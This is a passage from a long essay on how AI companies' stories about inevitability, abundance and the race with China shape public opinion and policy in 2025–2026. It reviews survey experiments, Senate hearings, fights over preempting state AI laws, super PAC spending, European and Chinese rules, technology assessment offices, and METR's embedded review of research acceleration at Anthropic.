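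In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott drew much the same distinction as Geuss, between believing that an arrangement is just and only believing that nobody can change it. He rejected the idea that most subordinate people think their arrangement is just. He found resignation more plausible, though he thought scholars exaggerated that too. A claim that a change is inevitable can work even if people are only resigned to the change. A clerk who thinks AI will take her job whatever she does has no reason to campaign against it, even if she thinks it unfair.

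### Learning to like what seems certain

Some psychologists think that resignation can turn into approval. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this before the American presidential election of 2000 by giving nearly 300 people different forecasts of whether George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Supporters of both parties rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if they opposed him. People who supported neither party did not. The researchers found a similar pattern among students who read about changes to their tuition fees, again only when the stakes were high. In their 2002 paper, they concluded that people make the best of an outcome they care about and expect to have to live with.

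Kristin Laurin (2018) found that people in San Francisco viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before. In Ontario, after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers remembered having smoked less in those places than they had reported earlier. Americans became more favourable to Donald Trump's presidency in the days after his inauguration in 2017, including people who disliked him. All three outcomes had been practically certain beforehand, but people still adjusted further once they took effect.

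These findings suggest how inevitability claims could help AI companies. If people believe that AI will transform their work whatever they do, they may start looking for its good side, and look harder once the AI system is in their office. But the effect can reverse. In a 2012 paper, Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower speed limits. Those who read that it would definitely happen liked the plan more than a comparison group did, while those who read that it would probably happen liked it less. People seem to react against a restriction when they think they can still prevent it. When executives say that AI is unstoppable while senators discuss how to stop it, the public may respond like the people who were told the lower limits were only probable.

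Nobody seems to have run the matching experiment on AI. Researchers would tell some people that very powerful AI is certain to arrive and others that governments could still prevent it, while describing the same benefits and harms to both groups. They could then compare how much each group liked the prospect and how strongly each supported regulation. Cornell researchers registered a related trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), in which they planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology either replacing workers or making them more productive. That design tests beliefs about what technology does to jobs, but not beliefs about whether AI is inevitable.

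### What one speech can change

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran the largest experiment on optimistic and pessimistic accounts of AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned about 8,100 of them to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician. The other 3,304 read no speech.

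The optimistic speech said that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to promote them. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue.

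Among people who read no speech, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. When the researchers offered three Change.org petitions, one matching each speech, 45 per cent said they would sign one. The table shows the effect of each speech in percentage points, adjusted for age, education, occupation and other characteristics.

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
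|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The optimistic speech therefore did what an AI company would want, but only slightly, and the evidence for its effect on demand for intervention is fragile. If the speech made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 3% of the time in the adjusted calculation and nearly 10% of the time in a simpler test without the adjustments. The effect was clear only in the United States, where demand fell by 5.7 points. In Italy, demand did not fall. When the researchers left out people who failed an attention check, the overall effect shrank to 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of the pessimistic speech held up much better.

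The optimistic speech did not make people more hostile to particular rules either. Respondents who had read any of the speeches, including the optimistic one, were slightly more likely to pick constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education from a list of policies. Many people probably have no settled opinion about AI policy, so their answers depend partly on how a survey puts the question.

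About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found that the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention, so the effect of a single speech evidently wears off. Executives repeat their message for years, which might make its effect last, but their critics also repeat theirs.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested a narrower optimistic claim on 2,142 Americans. One group read that AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use, another read that AI might consume as much electricity as a whole country, and a comparison group read nothing. The researchers attributed each message to either a scientist or a news report, but the source made almost no difference.

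The messages strongly affected what people believed about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised their expectations by about 21 points and the negative one lowered them by 29. Opinions about regulation moved much less. In the comparison group, average support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies was about 42 on the same scale. The negative message raised support by 5.4 points, and the positive message lowered it by 4.2. The positive message's effect was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.069), even though the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction and is easier to pass. With a two-sided test, the negative message's effect would have narrowly missed that level too.

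Positive messaging about AI did more to increase support for public spending. It raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by about 15 points, though the message had praised AI for saving energy in buildings and so argued almost directly for that subsidy. Still, optimism may help companies that want governments to help pay for AI more than it helps companies that want to avoid rules.

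Neither experiment used a message from an AI company. People might doubt a chief executive's promises more than a politician's or a scientist's, or they might trust someone who knows the technology.

Trying the product may persuade people more than hearing about it. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia asked 1,041 British adults in July 2023 to do three office tasks, and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. The encouraged group came to think better of AI and became less keen on government limits on it. They also became more supportive of generous social policy, perhaps because they expected to cope with AI themselves but worried about others. ChatGPT was still new then, and the years of use since have not made the public as a whole enthusiastic about AI.

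### What people thought in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American adults conducted in February and March. Two-thirds had used AI in the previous month. Only 17 per cent expected its effect on the country over the next ten years to be positive, while 42 per cent expected it to be negative and 32 per cent thought the good and the bad would be equal. Sixty-five per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats, while 8 per cent said it had done too much.

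The public does believe part of what AI leaders say. In the same survey, 57 per cent expected AI to benefit medical research, the promise Amodei argues for in most detail. But only 19 per cent expected it to benefit the economy, so the promise of abundance has convinced few people. Even among those who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

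The argument about China has not persuaded most voters to give up regulation. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping America's lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority chose stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it on those terms. But in a survey the year before, most voters had wanted the United States to stay ahead and to slow China down. The choice also had no consequences for respondents, who might answer differently if a Chinese company announced a model far better than any American one.

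Similar preferences appear outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

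People disagreed more about who should write the rules. Respondents in Britain, China, Germany and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People who trusted technology firms supported regulation about as much as those who did not trust them, so a company that wins the public's trust may still face demands for regulation.

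Lundgren and Tallberg also found that an elite of highly educated, well-paid managers and professionals favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents did. This suggests that the case for rapid innovation appeals more to people near the top, as Abercrombie, Hill and Turner would have predicted. But the elite preferred government rules to industry rules more strongly than everyone else did, so they had not simply adopted the industry's outlook.

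### Why distrust can coexist with persuasion, and with inaction

An experiment measures how much a message changes opinion, while a poll measures where opinion stands after people have heard many messages and formed their own impressions. If 64 out of 100 people want politicians to intervene and an optimistic speech changes the minds of two or three, about 61 still want intervention. A pessimistic speech would raise the number to about 71. Demand for intervention also rose among people who heard the balanced speech. The industry's message may therefore persuade a few people and still leave most of the public wanting intervention. Polls also can't show how much more hostile the public would be if the companies had said nothing.

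AI executives have responded to this distrust with more optimism. In *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, Wilkins (2026) mocks them for treating public anger as a messaging problem and cites Zuckerberg's 6,500-word letter as an example. The experiments give little reason to expect that another such letter will change many minds.

But public dislike does little to an industry if people don't act on it. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, both the optimistic and the balanced speech made people slightly less likely to say they would sign a petition, although the balanced speech made them more likely to want intervention. This may be because someone who has just read that AI could create or destroy jobs wants politicians to do something but doesn't know what to ask for. About 3 per cent of respondents went on to sign, and the researchers could not link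 the signatures to the speeches. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition and 12 per cent the optimistic one.

Nearly 43 per cent of all respondents were willing to sign but only 3 per cent did, partly because the survey offered the link only on its final screen. The gap also illustrates the problem Heath saw in strikes, because someone who leaves the signing to others benefits equally if the campaign succeeds. In the follow-up survey, about half of respondents said they had become active on the subject or would do so, but mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. Scott would recognise this kind of dissent, which an executive or a senator could easily miss.

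Voters also had no obvious party to choose. Battiston and colleagues found that the main parties in all three countries rarely mentioned AI in their election programmes or their leaders' Facebook posts. They suggest that politicians kept quiet because nobody knew who would win or lose from AI, and because the subject did not seem to rouse supporters. By the autumn of 2026, senators from both American parties were criticising AI executives in public, but voters had not yet divided along party lines. When the Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight subjects better or worse than Trump, 24 per cent said "about the same" on AI regulation, the highest share for any subject. A voter who wants stricter rules but sees no difference between the parties will probably vote on another issue, such as prices or immigration.

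Many people who distrust AI also use it, but that doesn't mean they approve of it. Mount noted that people may go along with an arrangement because they see no realistic alternative, without thinking it fair. An accountant whose rivals all use AI may have to use it too, much as a weaver whose trade had collapsed might have had to work in a mill. In the Annenberg survey, 41 per cent of employed respondents worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and learning to use it is one of the few precautions they can take on their own.

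## Do these stories change what governments do?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but Congress had not passed a general law on it by the November 2026 elections. Lawmakers may believe the industry's account of AI even though most voters don't. Or AI companies may have enough money and access to the president to get light rules whatever story they tell. To tell these explanations apart, we need cases in which an industry's story and its money would lead to different policies.

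### Five ways a story could matter

A story about technology could affect a government in at least five ways:

- It could set the agenda. Senators who hear mostly about a race with China may spend their time on chips and forget about AI in hiring.
- It could narrow the options. An official who thinks AI is inevitable has no reason to study how to slow it down.
- It could shift the burden of proof, so that a state has to show that a safety rule won't harm innovation before a company has to show that its model is safe.
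- It could make companies the accepted experts, whom officials consult first and trust most.
- It could give officials reasons for what they already want. A president who would protect a donor's company anyway can say that he is protecting the country's lead.

In the last case the story changes nobody's mind, but it may still matter, because judges and voters are more likely to accept a decision justified by national security than one justified as a favour to a friend.

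In an experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested the first route by emailing more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Emails that told a story drew about as much interest as emails that offered expert information. The experiment measured interest by clicks on links, which don't show whether the emails changed how legislators voted.

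### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for industry stories in six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified for a total of 15 hours, including Altman, Amodei, executives from Microsoft and Nvidia, academics, news publishers and former employees of AI companies. Leach read the testimony and the senators' remarks, marked passages of about three lines each, and grouped them by theme.

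Witnesses and senators both assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Leach calls the third assumption "AI nationalism".

The best evidence that senators picked up the industry's claims comes from what they said about AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed the same two examples among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

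The evidence is weaker for the other two assumptions, because the senators Leach quotes spoke first. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and William Dally of Nvidia used the same image at the third. Chris Coons, another Democrat, worried about Chinese values at the first hearing, and the executive who warned against copying China's rules did not testify until the fifth. The senators may have learned these ideas from the industry earlier, but they could also have got them from other sources, such as newspapers.

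Leach argues that senators did not consider laws to slow AI because they believed it was inevitable. Blumenthal did say of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." But in September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence for the most powerful models, an idea Altman had supported at the first hearing. So even if this belief led senators to dismiss a pause, some still proposed strict regulation.

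The study doesn't compare these hearings with ones where industry was absent, or check whether the assumptions carried over into votes or laws. It also overstates the industry's presence. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but only eight of the 21 witnesses represented technology companies. Leach also dismisses the promised benefits as hype that the technology will never fulfill. Altman had promised that AI would help people "make new discoveries", and in mathematics it now has, so senators who believed him on that point were not misled.

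### Three accounts with one way out each

Stories from outside companies could also narrow the choices. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts, each chosen to represent a different view of AI. Andreessen's manifesto represents the accelerationists. A statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, represents people who fear extinction. The research principles of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with marginalised communities, represent critics of AI's present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text promotes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much people can still decide.

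As Oldenburg and Papyshev read them, each text treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the writers' remedy. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments agree on an international "off switch". Andreessen expects prosperity if governments leave markets alone. DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities and researchers change who controls it. Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three crowd out a more practical approach, in which regulators watch what AI systems do and adjust the rules based on what they learn.

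This is a useful warning to the industry's critics, who can also talk as if only one choice were left. But calling all three texts deterministic uses the word too loosely. DAIR says that people may refuse to build a technology, which is the opposite of claiming that it is inevitable. Narrowing the options is also sometimes right, as when a doctor correctly says that only surgery will save a patient. Whether MIRI's list of options is too short depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be, which nobody can find out by analysing MIRI's prose.

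Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in official policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI treated the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of danger, and Trump's order of January 2025 described AI as a contest for global leadership. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved.

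A 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, but their plans differed with their politics and economies. Because they shared the same story, something else must explain the differences in their plans.

### The fight over state AI laws

The American dispute over preemption, in which a national rule overrides state rules, is a good case because politicians had to vote on it and defend their positions in public. Supporters argue that an AI model is the same product in Ohio as in Oregon, so complying with fifty sets of rules would waste money, hurt small firms most and help China catch up. The argument has some merit, since even people who want strict rules might prefer one good national law. But in 2025 Congress had no national law ready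 to replace the state ones.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban was a short passage in a tax and spending bill of about a thousand pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it, so no story about AI can have persuaded her to support it.

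On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort after talks on a five-year version broke down. She wanted to protect children online and keep her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Many Republican governors also objected to losing their powers. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he was sure to lose. Still, a Republican Senate had rejected a measure that much of the industry wanted and that supporters defended by citing competition with China.

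Republicans tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but the final bill left preemption out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and it threatened to withhold some federal grants from states with such laws (ABC News, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). Trump argued that letting states add their own rules was too risky in the race with China. The "minimally burdensome" standard shifts the burden of proof by measuring a law's burden on companies and not the harm it prevents.

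An executive order can't cancel a state law, and this one did not deter many legislators. By June 2026 there was no sign that the administration had sued a state under the order or withheld money, and states had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

In July the administration published a proposal aimed at state AI laws. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed. In August the Justice Department supported Musk's company xAI in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The White House had earlier said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children.

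Meanwhile, Congress began to offer more in return for preemption. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

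Negotiators on a Senate draft wanted to go further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But by mid-September no bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Maria Cantwell, a senior Democratic senator, opposed overriding state laws if the national standard was too weak.

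Supporters of preemption used the argument about China throughout. It appears to have worked best with a president who already agreed with it. It didn't persuade the Senate in 2025, and it was of little use in the states.

### Could money and power explain it all?

Officials may do what AI companies want without believing any of these stories. Companies can pay lobbyists, fund campaigns and meet the president. Politicians may also favour light rules out of party loyalty, or protect AI companies because they fear China, just as they protect missile makers, which don't promise abundance.

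OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, spent about $24 million in 2024.

Access may matter more than lobbying. Huang and Sacks advise Trump, according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), and Trump has called for unfettered AI development to outpace China. Daly and Condon's *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups brought against Musk's company xAI for running dozens of gas turbines in Mississippi without a permit, near homes and schools. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have the judge dismiss it, arguing that the data centre the turbines power was "critical to the economy" and to the military. Musk had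 given more to Trump's campaign than anyone else. The department may have believed its argument or been doing a donor a favour, and it is hard to tell which because its motion would look much the same in both cases.

The industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, funds that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light national rules that override state laws. Besides Brockman, its biggest donors include Andreessen and Horowitz, who each gave $25 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the funds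 backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

The clearest target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the state's main AI safety law and was running for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from official filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By Stan's slightly higher figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, although his side had spent more. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

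After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The largest amount was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On election night, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

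These results are a poor measure of what political spending can achieve. Republicans lost seats across the country, so many of the industry's candidates would have lost with or without its help. Those who won safe seats would probably have won anyway. Some legislators may have dropped a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, and that would not appear in any election result. The sums were also small for this industry, since OpenAI alone takes in more than $79 million a day.

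Congress may also have failed to act because it usually fails to act. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington around 2000. It found that policy on most of them had not changed after four years, and that the side with more money won only slightly more often. Strict safety rules and preemption, which the industry wanted most, would both have required a new law, and Congress had passed neither by the 2026 elections. The lack of safety rules may therefore not be due to the industry's story or money.

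### When executives asked for caution

If officials took their opinions from AI executives, they should have become more willing to regulate in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for caution.

Republican leaders in Washington resisted limits on AI despite the industry's warnings that it could wipe out humanity. According to Roll Call, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said these fears were overstated and companies could "self-police". He opposed a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". Two weeks later, on the day of the voluntary accord at the White House, Trump promised never to stifle AI, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

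Trump and Johnson had accepted the industry's claims about growth and China, which suited them, and dismissed its warnings about danger. They also trusted the companies to regulate themselves but not to judge whether regulation was needed. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had cast the only vote to keep the ten-year ban in 2025, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, though he also wanted the industry to start by regulating itself.

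But the industry's message was mixed. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the fears. Trump sat between Huang and Musk at the White House lunch on 29 September and could listen to whichever view he preferred. The episode therefore can't show what would happen if the whole industry asked for the same law.

Money also doesn't easily explain Trump's decision, because Musk, his largest donor, had asked for more caution and Trump refused. Perhaps Trump thought Musk didn't mean it, or cared more about the stock market. But Trump and Johnson may simply have believed what they said about China. Part of that belief is reasonable, because Chinese companies do build strong models. Trump and Johnson gave less support for their claim that American safety rules would make the country lose its lead.

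### States that regulated anyway

State laws are a useful test because the same stories and many of the same lobbyists reached state capitals too. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

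Party control can't explain the difference, since Democrats ran California in both years. ABC News reports that governors thought the earlier, broader state bills were too burdensome for the industry's development. This is a sign that the options narrowed, because the stricter approach was abandoned and the lighter one became the model for other states. But California's governor also has a practical reason to worry about upsetting AI companies, because many pay taxes there.

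New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order, once legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Hochul resisted the president, but she also gave the industry some of what it wanted.

An Illinois law requires large AI companies to plan for catastrophic risks and have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their plans. Republicans and Democrats passed it almost unanimously. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, he said that AI could "vastly improve our quality of life" if people managed it properly, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Pritzker signed the law while believing in AI's benefits, so belief in abundance doesn't have to lead to light regulation. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation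 bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that he blamed "special interests" for Congress's failure to act.

Colorado, where Democrats also held power, did the opposite and repealed its law on discrimination by AI systems. Other states dropped attempts to hold developers responsible for bias. Mulgan would expect this, because states were passing laws about the catastrophes that AI companies warn of and giving up on regulating a harm that the companies mention less. But a law on catastrophe affects only a few large developers, while Colorado's would also have affected thousands of employers, banks and landlords, who had good reason to oppose it. States have also restricted chatbots that talk to children, so their AI laws are not only about catastrophe.

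### Europe and China

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, although France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for the most general models, partly to protect young European companies. The Act sets stricter duties for uses it calls high-risk, such as hiring and credit. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that critics of AI's present harms influenced the Act. This shows that governments can favor a rival story over an industry's own, at least where the main AI companies are foreign.

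European officials then reconsidered the Act. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, argued in a report for the European Commission that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to important parts of the Act. That November the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules by up to sixteen months. Draghi's argument and the companies' pressure probably both contributed, but there was also a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

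China's rules undermine the claim that a country in a race can't regulate without falling behind. Since August 2023 the government has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow content rules, and many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025 services have also had to label AI-generated material. The final 2023 rules were milder than the draft, though, apparently because officials wanted Chinese AI to develop quickly enough to compete.

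But the Chinese rules aim largely at keeping political control over what people read. They show that a government can impose real burdens on AI companies and still have strong ones, though the waiting periods Amodei wants might harm those companies more.

### How strong is the evidence?

There is good evidence that officials use these stories to justify decisions, as Trump, Johnson and the Justice Department all did in public. The evidence on whether they would have decided differently without the stories is much weaker. Greene's vote shows that a measure can pass one chamber without persuading everyone who votes for it. The Senate's vote about six weeks later shows that a familiar argument about China can fail even when combined with heavy lobbying.

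Stories probably influence what officials consider more than how they finally vote. Blumenthal treated a pause as unrealistic while proposing licences, and California replaced a bill about preventing harm with one mostly about disclosure. But in both cases, the officials could have reached the same position by counting votes or tax revenue. Historians may learn more when they can compare officials' private messages with what lobbyists sent.

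A partial test will come sooner, because Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, after a campaign in which AI was rarely the main issue (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The companies, their money and their Chinese rivals will be much the same. If Congress quickly starts passing strict AI laws, party control will look like the main cause of its earlier inaction. If Democratic leaders also say that they can't risk losing to China, it will be harder to dismiss that story as a convenient excuse for Republicans.

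## How can a democracy check what an industry says about the future?

Trump and Johnson believed the AI industry's promises of growth but not its warnings of disaster, and testing either would have been hard. An inspector under the 1833 Factory Act could walk into a mill and see whether children under nine were working there, but no one can check a forecast about the 2030s by direct observation. But outsiders can check the claims about the present that a forecast depends on, such as how quickly models are improving.

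The companies hold much of the evidence for those claims. Barkett argues that journalists, critics and regulators could contest earlier visions of technology, but that so few outsiders understand today's AI systems that the companies have more power to define what the systems mean. Governments also promote visions of the future, but voters can remove them from office.

Many of the experts also work for the companies, or may soon. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a September letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

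### Experts who work for the legislature

Congress once had its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 largely because members felt outmatched by the president's specialists. Six Democrats and six Republicans, drawn equally from the Senate and the House, governed the office. For each major study, OTA staff consulted a panel that could include scientists, companies, unions and campaigners. The staff then set out Congress's options and the likely effects of each, without recommending one. The office produced about 750 studies.

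Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) sometimes tested promises about future technology. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later the secretary of defence, wrote in a paper for the OTA that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The OTA asked outside experts to review it and, when they supported Carter, let it stand. More than forty years later, nobody has built such a defence.

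The OTA also influenced some laws. In 1983 its staff found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment the next year. Some thought it leaned towards the Democrats. Others complained that its studies took too long, often more than a year, and that Congress could get similar advice elsewhere. The new majority had also promised to cut government and wanted to start with Congress's own budget, and closing the office saved about $22 million a year. That explains the closure well enough without the ideology of the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", which was written by people close to Gingrich, the new Speaker.

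European parliaments kept their technology assessment offices. France set one up in 1983, Britain in 1989 and Germany in 1990. The German parliament pays an outside research institute to run its office. The British office is known for briefings of a few pages that members can read before a debate. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has had a technology assessment team since 2019.

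Such an office is good at testing whether a promise is technically plausible and at identifying choices the speaker has left out. Carter could do this for missile defence because the physics was well known. An office that assessed AI today would also need figures that companies keep secret.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, got much closer to such figures in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

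METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One of its main measures was an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

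Readers can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

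METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

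The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though it said it based this on its expectations for future models.

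METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in the spring. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed but found the company's evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". The mixed verdict suggests that METR was not simply trying to please or embarrass the company.

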